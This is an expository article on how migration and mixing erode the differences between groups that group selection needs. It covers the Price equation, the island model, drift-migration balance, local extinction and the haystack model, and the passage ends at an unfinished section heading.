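# Migration and Mixing Between Groups: How Movement Erodes the Differences That Group Selection Needs

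## Why does group selection need groups to differ?

Group selection is the change in a trait's frequency that occurs because groups with more of the trait grow, survive or spread more than groups with less of it. Since Darwin, biologists have used it mainly to explain altruism, a term that in biology implies nothing about motive. *Biological Altruism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a behaviour as altruistic when it increases the expected number of offspring of other organisms and reduces that of the organism performing it. Alarm calls are a standard example. An animal that calls out when it sees a predator helps its neighbours but exposes itself, so on average it should leave fewer young than a neighbour that keeps quiet.

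Natural selection should eliminate a trait that leads individuals to sacrifice themselves for their group. Darwin recognized this problem in human tribes. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he remarked that a man ready to die rather than betray his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his character. He also thought that a tribe with many such members would defeat most other tribes, and that this too would be natural selection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* describes the idea's later history. Until the Second World War, biologists commonly assumed that selection on groups and selection on individuals act in the same direction. Vero Wynne-Edwards then tried to explain all animal population dynamics by group selection. John Maynard Smith (1964) and George Williams (1966) objected that benefits to the individual or its genes adequately explain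 apparent sacrifice, and for about a decade group selection seemed to have been refuted. In the mid-1970s, David Sloan Wilson and several others reopened the question with new models, and Michael Wade showed in laboratory populations of flour beetles that selection among groups can produce a strong evolutionary response.

In the new models, altruists and selfish types within a group receive the same help, but only the altruists sacrifice anything to provide it, so their share of the group falls. However, groups with many altruists produce more offspring than groups with few. A trait can therefore become less common within every group and still become more common in the whole population, because the groups where it is common contribute more to the total. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* mentions the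 evolution of altruism among its applications.

If every group has the same share of altruists, the reversal cannot happen, because all groups produce equally while the altruists' share still falls within each one. For a simple kind of altruism, we can calculate exactly how large the differences between groups must be.

### The two-level Price equation

George Price published an equation for the change in the average of any trait in 1970, and in 1972 he extended it to selection at several levels. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation in full generality. The version for altruism can be derived in a few lines.

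Suppose a large population lives in groups, and each individual is either an altruist (x = 1) or a selfish type (x = 0). Let p stand for the share of altruists in an individual's own group, and P for their share in the whole population. The fitness of an individual, meaning the number of offspring it leaves, is

w = 1 + b × p − c × x

Each individual has a baseline of one offspring, and an altruist has c fewer. Its help adds b offspring to the group's total, divided equally among all members, including itself, so each member of a group with a share p of altruists gains b × p. Offspring have the same type as their parent.

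The altruists' share in the next generation is the number of their offspring divided by the number of all offspring. Per head of the parent population, that is the average of w × x divided by the average fitness, W. Subtract the old share P, multiply through by W, and what remains is the covariance of fitness and type, a measure of how far the two go up and down together:

W × ΔP = Cov(w, x)

This is the Price equation for the case in which offspring copy their parents perfectly (the general form has a second term for any differences between parent and offspring). Groups come in when one splits the covariance in two. The average fitness in a group is 1 + (b − c) × p, so the more altruists a group has, the better it does, provided that b exceeds c. The covariance between a group's average fitness and its share of altruists is (b − c) × V_between. Here V_between is the between-group variance: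 how much p differs from group to group, with larger groups weighing more. Inside a group only the cost separates altruists from the rest, and the covariance there is −c × p × (1 − p). Its average over all groups is −c × V_within, where V_within, the within-group variance, measures how much individuals in the same group differ. Together:

W × ΔP = (b − c) × V_between − c × V_within

The term in V_between represents selection between groups, which favours altruists, and the term in V_within represents selection within groups, which always works against them. "Group fitness" in this equation means the average fitness of a group's members. Some biologists instead use the phrase to mean a group's success in reproducing as a group. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, a paper on altruism in microbes, distinguishes the two meanings.

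The two variances add up to the total variance, V_total. Collecting the terms in c gives

W × ΔP = b × V_between − c × V_total

Now divide by V_total. The ratio V_between / V_total is F_ST, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced as a measure of population structure: the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 when groups are alike and 1 when each group is uniform and the groups differ. What is left on the right-hand side is b × F_ST − c, so altruists gain only if

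F_ST × b > c, that is, b/c > 1/F_ST

Beheim and Bell (2024) recount in *Why cultural distance can promote* that W. D. Hamilton, the theorist of kin selection, derived this threshold in 1975 using Price's method. When F_ST is 1, altruism spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. As F_ST approaches 0, the benefit-to-cost ratio that altruism needs grows without limit, and at 0 no benefit is large enough.

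### Two groups of a hundred

If one group of 100 has 80 altruists and another has 20, half the population is altruistic, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's share of altruists is 0.3 from the overall share, so the between-group variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and F_ST is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The threshold for b/c is therefore 1/0.36, or about 2.8. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, b/c is 5, so altruists should gain.

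| | Group with 80% | Group with 20% | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Offspring per selfish type | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 104 | 20 | 124 |
| Selfish types in the next generation | 28 | 88 | 116 |
| Altruists' share in the next generation | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Altruists leave fewer offspring than their neighbours in both groups, so their share of each group falls. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 51.7%. The equation gives the same increase. The between-group term is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 and the within-group term is −0.1 × 0.16 = −0.016. Their sum, 0.020, divided by the average fitness of 1.2, is just under 0.017.

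The last column of the table shows where the gain comes from. Most altruists live in the group that is rich in altruists, so the average altruist is in a group that is 68% altruistic, while the average selfish individual is in one that is 32% altruistic. The difference is 0.36, which is F_ST again. In this model, F_ST generally equals the difference between the average share of altruists in an altruist's group and in a selfish individual's group. Multiplying F_ST by b gives the extra help that altruists receive on average, and they do better than selfish individuals if that extra help exceeds what they lose by helping.

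If the groups instead have 55 and 45 altruists and nothing else changes, the between-group variance falls to 0.0025 and F_ST to 0.01. On average, an altruist's group is now 50.5% altruists and a selfish individual's is 49.5%. That one-point difference gives altruists 0.005 more offspring, while the cost of altruism is still 0.1. Altruists fall to about 53.0% in one group and 42.9% in the other, and overall from 50% to about 48.0%. At this F_ST, altruism would spread only if its benefit were more than 100 times its cost. With b/c at 5, the break-even F_ST is 0.2, which corresponds to groups with roughly 72% and 28% altruists.

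A split of 55 and 45 is about what chance produces. If groups of 100 form at random from a population that is half altruists, their shares of altruists vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and F_ST is on average about 1/100. The condition for altruists to gain then becomes b/100 > c. Since b/100 is the part of the benefit that comes back to the altruist itself, "altruism" can spread in randomly formed groups only if the actor gains overall from its own act. Real sacrifice can spread only if groups differ by more than chance produces.

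The same ratio appears in models that look rather different. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, models how hard individuals compete with their neighbours for the group's resources, on a scale from 0 to 1. An individual that competes harder gets a larger share of what its group produces, but the group produces less as its members compete more. Selection within groups therefore increases competitiveness, while selection among groups reduces it. The two balance when competitiveness equals one minus the between-group share of variance. If all groups are alike, competitiveness rises to its maximum and group output falls to zero.

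### What the condition assumes

The example lets the first group send 132 offspring into the next generation and the second group 108. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* likewise assumes that each group's size changes in proportion to its relative payoff. If each group instead occupies a patch of ground that can feed exactly 100 animals, the first group has no more descendants than the second. The shares inside the groups still fall to 78.8% and 18.5%, and the overall share drops to 48.7%, even though F_ST is 0.36 throughout. Frank makes the general point that when space or resources fix every group's output, little selection occurs among groups and selection within them dominates. Group selection therefore needs groups to differ, but it also needs the more productive groups to turn their advantage into more descendants, which competition among neighbours can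 prevent.

The condition b/c > 1/F_ST also assumes that benefits are additive, so an altruist loses the same c and gives the same b whether its neighbours are all altruists or all selfish. Beheim and Bell work out what happens when the value of a behaviour depends on how common it is. In some of these cases, differences between groups still help. One is the stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each safely catch a hare alone. There, a higher F_ST strengthens selection for the behaviour that is better for the group. Where people gain from taking different roles, as in a whaling crew, a high F_ST can slow the spread of the beneficial trait, because each type is mostly grouped with its own kind and too rarely meets its complement. If fitness is not a linear function of the group's make-up, F_ST alone is not enough to describe the population. The condition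 therefore applies to altruism with additive effects, and F_ST is not a general measure of how cooperative a population will become.

### Description and cause

Given the fitness formula, the derivation is only algebra and adds no discovery about nature. The Price equation is true of any population because it only rearranges the definition of an average. Macdonald (2015), in *The Price Equation*, calls it a trivial but useful algebraic identity. Gardner reports a stronger criticism from Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation defines selection, but making a prediction requires a model with assumptions about who gains what from whom. This defence seems fair, but it also limits what one can conclude from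 a positive between-group term.

Suppose a trait gives its bearer 0.1 extra offspring, does nothing for anyone else, and is carried by 80% of one of the same two groups and 20% of the other. The group with more bearers has the higher average fitness because it contains more of the fitter individuals. The between-group term is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 and the within-group term is 0.016, so 36% of the selection is counted as between groups, yet no individual would do better or worse by living in the other group. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main disputes is whether a difference between groups causes evolutionary change or is a statistical by-product of selection on individuals. A rival method, contextual analysis, estimates how a group's make-up affects an individual's fitness when the individual's own trait is held fixed. For this trait it gives zero, which looks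 like the right answer. Gardner nonetheless rejects it as an account of group selection because it always treats the individual as the thing that selection acts on. The choice between the two methods is partly about what "group selection" should mean. Finding out whether groups matter causally requires knowing the mechanism or selecting among groups by experiment, as Wade did with his beetles.

Kin selection, the older rival explanation of altruism, holds that a gene for helping spreads because the relatives who receive the help tend to carry copies of it. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as r × b > c, where r is relatedness. Gardner shows that this rule and F_ST × b > c are alike because both come from the same covariance between trait and fitness. The kin version divides the covariance into the effect of an individual's own trait and the effect of its partners' traits, while the group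 version divides it into differences between groups and differences inside them. Frank identifies r in a group-structured population with the between-group share of variance, which makes F_ST and relatedness the same quantity. Many theorists therefore hold that the two are accounts of one process and that the long debate was, in Gardner's phrase, "largely over nothing". Not everyone agrees. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) treats them as different concepts, with kin selection as something that can happen inside a multilevel process. The philosopher Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson accept that a model with fitnesses for individuals alone gives the right numbers, but they hold that only the two-level description represents the causes correctly. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured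 Populations*, prove that the two descriptions translate into each other and recommend switching between them. Macdonald reports a case from Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha that favours the dissenters: a gene that gets into more than its fair share of an organism's eggs or sperm while harming the organism. The obvious description is that selection favours the gene at one level and opposes it at another, and a single sum of costs and benefits hides this. For the additive model the two approaches give the same threshold, so the condition on F_ST holds whoever is right about causes.

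The equation also covers only one generation at a time. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith point out that the fitnesses and present make-up of the groups determine the altruists' share in the next generation only. Predicting the generation after that requires knowing how the next groups form. If the groups of 80% and 20% altruists stay isolated and grow without limit, the altruists' overall share rises for eight generations, to about 59%, then falls and eventually goes to zero. By the eighth generation, more than four-fifths of the population lives in the more altruistic group, whose share of altruists has fallen below 70%, and F_ST has dropped below the break-even value of 0.2. Altruism can last in this model only if some process keeps producing groups that differ. Migration works against any such process because it lowers F_ST by carrying members from one group into another.

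## How fast does migration make groups alike?

The simplest model of migration between groups is the island model, which Wright (1931) introduced in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*. In this model, a species lives in many groups of equal size. Every generation, each group sends a fraction m (the migration rate) of its members to a common pool and takes the same number of newcomers from it. The pool mixes completely, so a newcomer is equally likely to come from any group. Wright (1942), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, conceded that real immigrants come mostly from neighbouring groups, but the island model makes it easy to calculate how fast groups become alike.

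Let p again be the share of altruists in a group and P their share in the whole population. After one round of migration, a fraction 1 − m of the group are residents, of whom a share p are altruists, and a fraction m are newcomers, of whom a share P are altruists. The group's new share is

p′ = (1 − m) × p + m × P

Subtracting P from both sides gives

p′ − P = (1 − m) × (p − P)

So every group keeps a fraction 1 − m of its distance from the average. The between-group variance is the average of the squared distances, so migration multiplies it by (1 − m)² each generation. Migration does not change the overall number of altruists, so the total variance stays the same and F_ST shrinks by the same factor. The variance within groups rises by as much as the variance between them falls. In the Price equation, this shrinks the term that favours altruists and increases the term that works against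 them.

The half-life of the differences is the number of generations t at which (1 − m)^(2t) = 1/2. It is about 34 generations when m is 0.01, 3.3 when m is 0.1, and just under 1 when m is 0.3. Migration rates of this size are ordinary in people. In *Group Selection by Selective Emigration*, Rogers (1990) lists rates for human populations ranging from 5.5% per generation in settlements around the Arctic Ocean to 44% in one sample of the !Kung of southern Africa. If these people had moved as the island model assumes, the differences between their groups would have halved in about six generations at the lowest rate and about 0.6 generations at the highest.

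In the earlier example of two groups with 80% and 20% altruists, F_ST starts at 0.36. With b/c at 5, altruism spreads only while F_ST stays above 0.2. We can ignore selection, since one generation of it widened the gap between the groups only from 60 percentage points to 60.3. At m = 0.1, migration alone takes the groups to 77% and 23% after one generation, about 74% and 26% after two, and about 72% and 28% after three. F_ST is then 0.19, so altruism has begun to decline in the population as a whole, although one group still has two and a half times as many altruists as the other. After about seventeen generations the groups reach 55% and 45%, and altruism would need a benefit 100 times its cost to avoid declining.

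| Migration rate m | Half-life of F_ST (generations) | Generations until F_ST is below 0.2 | Generations until 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34 | 30 | 178 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 |

Hössjer, Jorde and Ryman (2013) point out in *Quasi equilibrium approximations of the fixation index under neutrality* that a migrant pool drawn from the whole population includes the group's own members, so with s groups the true rate of immigration is m × (s − 1)/s. For two groups and m = 0.1, that is only 5%. If ten members of each group of 100 really changed places with ten from the other, the gap would shrink by a fifth per generation instead of a tenth. F_ST would then drop below 0.2 after two generations, and the groups would reach 55% and 45% after eight.

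### The balance between migration and chance

If nothing else happened, any migration would eventually make the groups identical, but in finite groups chance keeps creating new differences. Suppose each individual carries one copy of a gene, inherited from a single parent, as in bacteria. The next generation of a group consists of N individuals whose parents are drawn at random from the present members. If the share of altruists after migration is p′, the share in the next generation will differ from p′ by a random amount with variance p′ × (1 − p′)/N. Geneticists call this random change drift.

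On average over all groups, p′ × (1 − p′) is the within-group variance. Drift therefore turns a fraction 1/N of the within-group variance into between-group variance every generation. Writing F for F_ST, and measuring everything as a share of the total variance, we get

F′ = (1 − m)² × F + [1 − (1 − m)² × F]/N

The first term is what migration leaves of the old differences, and the second is what drift adds. The two processes balance when F′ equals F, which gives

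F = 1/[N − (N − 1) × (1 − m)²]

For small m, (1 − m)² is close to 1 − 2m, and for groups that are not tiny, N − 1 is close to N. The result simplifies to

F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 2Nm)

Animals and most plants carry two copies of each gene. A group of N individuals holds 2N copies, so drift is half as strong, and the balance is F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 4Nm). Hössjer and colleagues credit this formula to Wright's *Isolation by Distance* (1943), which also describes such local differences as a "possible basis for intergroup selection".

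Both formulas are approximations for low migration. If m is 1, every group forms afresh from the whole population. The exact one-copy expression then gives F_ST = 1/N, the same value as for the randomly formed groups in the previous section, while the simplified formula gives about half that. Wright's own exact expression gives zero because he assumed that the newcomers to every group match the population average perfectly. Real newcomers are a finite sample and differ from group to group by chance, so his expression understates F_ST when migration is heavy, as Hössjer and colleagues note.

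N and m appear in the simplified formulas only as the product Nm, the number of migrants a group receives per generation. Ten newcomers change a group of 10,000 much less than a group of 100, but the larger group also drifts a hundred times more slowly. Each generation, migration removes a fraction of about 2m of the existing differences between groups, while drift adds about 1/N of the within-group variance. F_ST depends on the ratio of these rates, 2Nm. A group of 100 with a migration rate of 1% and a group of 10,000 with a rate of 0.01% both receive one migrant per generation, and F_ST settles at about one third in both cases.

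The fraction that migrates still determines how long F_ST takes to reach its balance. Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, give a formula for the time F_ST needs to move halfway from an old value to a new balance. In the one-copy case it is ln(1/2)/ln[(1 − m)² × (1 − 1/N)]. This gives 23 generations for the groups of 100 and about 2,300 for the groups of 10,000. F_ST among large groups that exchange few members can therefore reflect conditions that ended long ago.

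### How many migrants altruism can bear

Altruists gain if b/c > 1/F_ST, as the previous section derived. Putting in the balance for one-copy inheritance gives

b/c > 1 + 2Nm

| Migrants per generation (Nm) | F_ST | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one every ten generations) | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 21 |

With b/c at 5, a group can receive at most two migrants per generation for altruism to spread. That is 2% of a group of 100 and 0.02% of a group of 10,000. Conservation biologists often recommend a similar number, one migrant per group per generation. According to the University of Maryland's *Evolution in Subdivided Populations*, this rule is meant to keep small populations from losing their genetic variety while still letting them diverge. By the one-copy formula, altruism would spread in a population managed this way if its benefit were more than three times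 its cost.

The threshold is approximate because it considers only the balance between migration and drift, ignoring selection on the trait itself. Rogers calls this the neutral approximation and considers it reasonable when selection is weak. It was surprisingly accurate in at least one model that he and Henry Harpending had studied. It is less accurate when the trait lowers fitness by as much as 0.1 per generation, as in the example of the two groups.

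A second difficulty seems to me more serious than the first would suggest, so it deserves a calculation.

 The island model keeps every group at size N, whereas b/c > 1/F_ST requires more productive groups to leave more descendants. Both can hold if, for instance, productive groups take over the sites of groups that have died out. Rogers analyses a case where they cannot: altruists benefit their group only by enabling it to send out more emigrants. Let g be the proportion by which an all-altruist group's emigrants outnumber those of an all-selfish group. Immigrants fill only a fraction m of the places in each group, so for small g the benefit in descendants is about m × g. In Rogers's version of the condition, this benefit times the ratio of between-group to within-group variance must exceed c. That ratio is 1/(2Nm) in the one-copy island model, so m cancels and the condition becomes

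g/c > 2N

In groups of 100, g would have to be more than 200 times the cost, however low the migration rate. Isolation keeps the groups different, but it also limits the emigration through which altruistic groups could benefit from the difference. The condition b/c > 1 + 2Nm thus describes a favourable case, in which a group's success does not depend on emigration.

### Migration from neighbours

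Crow and Aoki (1984), in *Group selection for a polygenic behavioral trait*, looked for the best measure of subdivision for judging whether group selection could favour an altruistic trait. They recommend G_ST, which the geneticist Masatoshi Nei had devised:

G_ST = (F₀ − F)/(1 − F)

Here F₀ is the probability that two copies of a gene from the same group are the same variant, and F is the same probability for two copies from the whole population. In the groups with 80% and 20% altruists, two random members of the same group are the same type with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two random members of the whole population are the same type with probability 0.5. G_ST is therefore 0.18/0.5 = 0.36, the same as F_ST. G_ST has the advantage of also working for genes with more than two variants and for many genes together.

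Crow and Aoki also derived the balance for a limited number of groups. For s groups of organisms with two copies of each gene, and with m including only migrants from other groups, G_ST is about 1/[1 + 4Nm × (s/(s − 1))²]. The squared factor raises 4Nm by about 2% when there are a hundred groups but quadruples it when there are two, so the same number of migrants makes two groups much more alike than it makes a large number of groups.

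For the same number of migrants, groups differ more when immigrants come only from neighbouring groups, and how much more depends on the shape of the habitat. Crow and Aoki found much greater differences when groups lie along a line than when they cover a surface, and Rogers reached the same conclusion. He compared the island model with a lattice, in which each group receives immigrants from its four nearest neighbours, and with a circle, in which it receives them from two. For 100 groups and a migration rate of 0.2, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance is about one and a half times the island value on the lattice and about fifteen times on the circle. A gene spreading around a circle has to pass through every group in between, while on a surface it can take many routes.

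Human data fit this pattern. The Arctic settlements lie roughly in a circle around the ocean. By Rogers's figures, the genetic differences among them, adjusted for group size and migration rate, are at least thirty times as large as those in any other human population for which he had such data.

It is less clear that altruism can benefit from these differences, which take a very long time to build up. At m = 0.2, the half-life of the approach to balance is 1.6 generations in the island model, 17 on the lattice of 100 groups and 878 on the circle. Rogers concludes that the circle's final balance is probably of little relevance to selection in real populations, which seldom stay the same for so long. Groups that already differ along the circle will also lose those differences slowly.

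### When groups die out and others replace them

The island model assumes that groups last forever. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*, let a fraction of groups die out each generation. Then k founders settle each empty site, and their offspring fill it. He compared two extremes, one in which all the founders of a new group come from a single surviving group and one in which they are a random sample of the whole population.

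In haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, F_ST is about 1/3 with one migrant per group per generation. If ten founders drawn at random from the whole population start each group that replaces an extinct one, the new groups differ only by chance and F_ST among them is 1/10, so extinction makes groups more alike. If all ten founders come from a single group, the new group keeps that group's differences from the others, and the small number of founders adds more. F_ST among the new groups is then 1/3 + (2/3)/10 = 0.4, so extinction makes groups more different.

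Even randomly mixed founders can increase the differences between groups if there are few enough of them. Slatkin's condition, rewritten for one-copy inheritance, is that the number of founders, k, must be smaller than 1 + 2Nm. With one migrant per generation (Nm = 1), two founders raise the variance and four lower it. Slatkin notes that most earlier models of group selection used randomly mixed founders. Those models therefore had less variance between groups for selection to act on than they would have had if colonists had travelled together.

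Slatkin's result depends on where the migrants come from. In the calculation above, they come from an outside source whose composition never changes. In a second model, the groups exchange members only with one another, and mutation supplies new variants. There, extinction always reduced diversity, because groups that descend from the same few survivors share recent ancestors. However, Slatkin measured diversity in this model by the effective number of gene variants in the whole population, so the result is weaker evidence about F_ST, the share of variety that lies between groups. Whitlock and McCauley, reviewing later theory and field studies, report that turnover usually raises F_ST. New groups tend to start from far fewer individuals than a site can hold, and many die out before migration can make them similar to other groups.

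### Can one read migration off F_ST?

Because measuring genes is easier than counting migrants in the wild, biologists have often measured F_ST and solved Wright's formula for the number of migrants, which gives Nm = (1/F_ST − 1)/4. In 1997, thirteen papers did this in the journal *Heredity* alone. Whitlock and McCauley object that the calculation depends on the island model's assumptions, which real populations are very likely to violate.

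Unequal migration alone can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose half of the groups receive ten migrants per generation and the other half almost none, for an average of five. F_ST is about 0.02 in the first half and close to 1 in the second, which averages to about 0.51. Using the formula to estimate migration from that average gives about a quarter of a migrant per generation, a twentieth of the true average.

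F_ST can be low even when two groups exchange no migrants. Populations that separated recently remain similar for many generations, and groups that receive migrants from the same third source become alike. Selection on the measured genes, or on genes close to them on the chromosome, can also raise or lower F_ST.

The N in the formula is also smaller than a headcount because it is the effective size, which reflects how many individuals contribute to the next generation. Whitlock and McCauley put the effective size at about a tenth of the actual number on average, with wide variation between species, so the actual number of migrants may be ten times the estimate or more. The same correction applies to b/c > 1 + 2Nm. If only a few members of each group breed, drift is stronger, groups differ more, and altruism can persist with more arrivals than a calculation using the headcount would allow.

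Even if every assumption holds, a sample of the usual size gives a very uncertain estimate of Nm, the number of migrants per generation. Whitlock and McCauley simulated island-model populations with a true value of 50. They sampled five genes from 50 individuals in each of ten groups, about what a typical field study collects, and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the estimates ran from 11 to 283. When F_ST is close to zero, a small error in measuring it produces a large error in Nm.

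Most of these objections don't affect F_ST as a measure of how much groups differ, and Whitlock and McCauley recommend using it for that purpose without converting it into a number of migrants. The condition b/c > 1/F_ST uses F_ST directly, but it requires the F_ST of the altruistic trait, and biologists usually measure genes that they presume to be neutral. According to Whitlock and McCauley, selection in the same direction everywhere tends to reduce differences between groups. Selection within groups opposes altruism everywhere, so F_ST measured from neutral genes may overestimate how much groups differ in altruism.

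Whitlock and McCauley still see some use for estimates of Nm. They expect the estimates to be correct within a few orders of magnitude, and more accurate where groups lie close together, migration is fairly high and samples are large. Comparing many species may also average out some of the errors. This precision is rarely enough to tell whether altruism can evolve, because the benefit must be three times the cost with one migrant per generation and twenty-one times the cost with ten.

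## What does the haystack model show about isolation and mixing?

In the island model, a few members of every group move in every generation. In the haystack model, groups live completely apart for several generations, and then the whole population mixes at once. John Maynard Smith published the haystack model in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), after Vero Wynne-Edwards had argued in 1962 that animals avoid starvation by limiting their own numbers. In Wynne-Edwards's account, animals gather in displays that reveal how dense the population is, and they breed less when it is crowded. Because this restraint leaves an individual with fewer offspring, it could have evolved only by group selection. Maynard Smith built the model to test how likely this was.

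### A year in the haystacks

The model describes a species of mouse that lives only in haystacks. Some mice are timid and others aggressive, and the timid ones are the altruists. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, sets out a simple version in which mice reproduce without sex. Two mice settle in each new haystack. They and their descendants breed there until harvest, and no mouse enters or leaves. At harvest the haystacks disappear, and all the mice run out into the meadow and mix. Two mice picked at random from the whole population settle in each of the next year's haystacks, and predators eat the rest.

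If both founders are the same type, all their descendants are that type too. Haystacks founded by two altruists produce the most mice by harvest. The crucial assumption is that when a haystack has one founder of each type, the selfish mouse's descendants eliminate the altruist's before harvest. Such a haystack produces no more mice than one founded by two selfish mice.

In Maynard Smith's original model, the mice reproduce sexually and a single fertilised female founds each haystack. She and her mate contribute four copies of the gene, and one aggressive copy is enough for aggression to take over, as David Sloan Wilson explains in an essay for ProSocial World. Every haystack is pure by harvest, so each mouse leaves with two identical copies. If mice mate only after they disperse, the four copies amount to two independent draws, one for each parent. Pure altruist haystacks are then no rarer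 than with two founders, and Bergstrom's version gives the same results.

### How productive must altruists be?

Let p be the altruists' share of the population when the haystacks are founded, and let a pure altruist haystack produce K times as many mice as any other. Both founders are altruists in a fraction p² of haystacks. The remaining 1 − p² are wholly selfish by harvest, so the altruists' share among the next founders is

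p′ = K × p² / (K × p² + 1 − p²)

This is larger than p only if

K > (1 + p)/p

With 200 haystacks and half the mice altruists (p = 0.5), 50 haystacks are purely altruist and 150 end up selfish. The altruists keep their share if their 50 haystacks produce as many mice as the other 150, so they gain only if an altruist haystack produces more than three times as many mice as a selfish one (K > 3). If only a tenth of the mice are altruists, 2 haystacks are purely altruist and 198 end up selfish, and K must exceed 11. Even when nearly all the mice are altruists, K must exceed 2.

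The minimum of 2 comes from comparing how a selfish mouse and an altruist each do when they settle with an altruist. The selfish mouse's descendants make up the whole output of an ordinary haystack. The altruist's make up half the output of an all-altruist haystack, which is K/2 times as many. If K is below 2, a founder leaves more descendants by being selfish whatever its partner is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Bergstrom proves that selfish types always win it if groups form at random. If K is above 2, the founders are in a stag hunt, in which a founder does best by being the same type as its partner. The population becomes all altruist if the altruists' share starts above 1/(K − 1), and all selfish if it starts below. With K at 4, the dividing line is one third. Altruists can therefore persist in a population where they are already common, but they cannot spread from a small minority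 unless chance first makes them common.

These thresholds assume that no mouse enters a haystack during the season. As an illustration that is not part of Maynard Smith's model, suppose that selfish migrants enter some of the pure altruist haystacks early enough for their descendants to take over by harvest. With p at 0.5 and 200 haystacks, 50 are pure altruist. If migrants enter 20% of those, 40 altruist haystacks remain against 160 selfish ones, and K must exceed 4. If they enter half, 25 remain against 175, and K must exceed 7.

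| Altruists' share at founding | Pure haystacks that migrants convert | Altruist haystacks at harvest | Selfish haystacks at harvest | K must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| 10% | none | 2 | 198 | 11 |
| 50% | 20% | 40 | 160 | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 175 | 7 |

Migrants also prevent altruists from taking over completely. If K is 4 and migrants convert 20% of pure haystacks every year, altruists increase when their share is between 50% and 83%. Above 83%, they lose more to the migrants than they gain from their higher output.

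It takes very few migrants to do this. If they arrive at random, an average of about 0.2 selfish migrants per pure haystack over the whole season is enough for 20% of those haystacks to receive at least one, and an average of 0.7 is enough for half. In the island model, a single newcomer changes the makeup of a group of 100 by at most one percentage point in the generation when it arrives, but in a haystack its descendants have the rest of the season to replace everyone else. *On the Evolutionary Edge of Migration as an Assortative Mating Device* (Stark, Behrens and Wang, 2008) describes migration and mutation as "rather perilous" to cooperation in the classical haystack model.

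### Why altruists have to leave

Isolation lets a haystack of altruists produce more mice, but those mice affect the rest of the population only when they leave. They then make up a larger share of the mice mixing in the meadow, so they colonise more of the next haystacks. Taylor and Wilson (1988), in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, consider what happens if every group reaches the same maximum size before dispersal. Altruism then cannot increase the number of mice that leave a group, and Taylor and Wilson expect selection never to favour it unless the group is completely inbred.

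The timing of the export matters too. Maynard Smith listed three conditions for group selection, which *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012), a blog post on the history of ecology, quotes from his paper. Groups must be reproductively isolated for a time, one or a few individuals must found each group, and a group that outgrows its food supply must not immediately start taking food from its more restrained neighbours. Otherwise, the restrained groups would lose the food they had saved before it had increased their numbers.

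Mixing also removes the differences between groups. At harvest every haystack is wholly altruist or wholly selfish, so F_ST is 1. The crowd in the meadow has no groups at all, and any differences among the next haystacks must come from the chance selection of founders. For groups with n independent founders, Powers, Penn and Watson (2012), in *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups*, give the variance of the altruists' share as p × (1 − p)/n. The total variance is p × (1 − p), so, as for any group formed at random,

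F_ST = 1/n

Two founders therefore give an F_ST of 0.5. F_ST depends on the number of founders, not the number of mice at harvest, so haystacks with thousands of mice can still differ greatly if each started with two.

Under the takeover assumption, larger founding groups are even worse for altruists, because a group stays altruistic only if every founder is an altruist. With p at 0.5, K must exceed 15 for four founders and 1,023 for ten. The general point holds without that assumption. In *Kin selection*, Wade modelled social behaviour within groups of one, two or more families and found that the evolution of altruism was severely restricted once a group included more than one family.

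### Altruism without pure groups

Maynard Smith's altruists survive only in haystacks without a single selfish founder. In his thesis *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), built around a paper he had published in 1975, Wilson showed that altruists don't need such pure groups to survive. He pointed out that most organisms move widely only during a short stage of life. A caterpillar stays on one or a few plants, while the butterfly it becomes crosses whole fields. Wilson used the term "trait group" for the small set of individuals that a trait affects. In his model, animals interact in trait groups, leave, reproduce, mix and settle into new groups, so each period of isolation lasts only one generation.

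Trait groups that form at random, like the random groups of 100 described earlier, favour only acts that benefit the actor. They still make some helpful behaviour easier to explain, because an act that benefits the actor but benefits its neighbours more would lose out in a single undivided population. Wilson later named such behaviour "weak altruism". According to Bergstrom, the biologist Alan Grafen replied that a better name would be "a self-interested refusal to be spiteful".

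Wilson also gave an example of how groups can differ by more than chance without any individual choosing its companions. Females settle at random, each lays five eggs, and the larvae of all the females in a group mix. If offspring copy their mother's type, every larva has four siblings of its own type, while the rest of the group is a random sample. An act by a larva that lowers its own fitness can then spread if the loss is less than four times the benefit to each of the others in the group. The larvae don't need to recognise their siblings as long as they stay in the same group, as a founder's descendants do in a haystack.

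In his thesis, Wilson accepted that kin selection could explain every trait that trait groups could explain. But he thought trait groups greatly increased the number of situations in which such traits could evolve.

### How long should groups stay apart?

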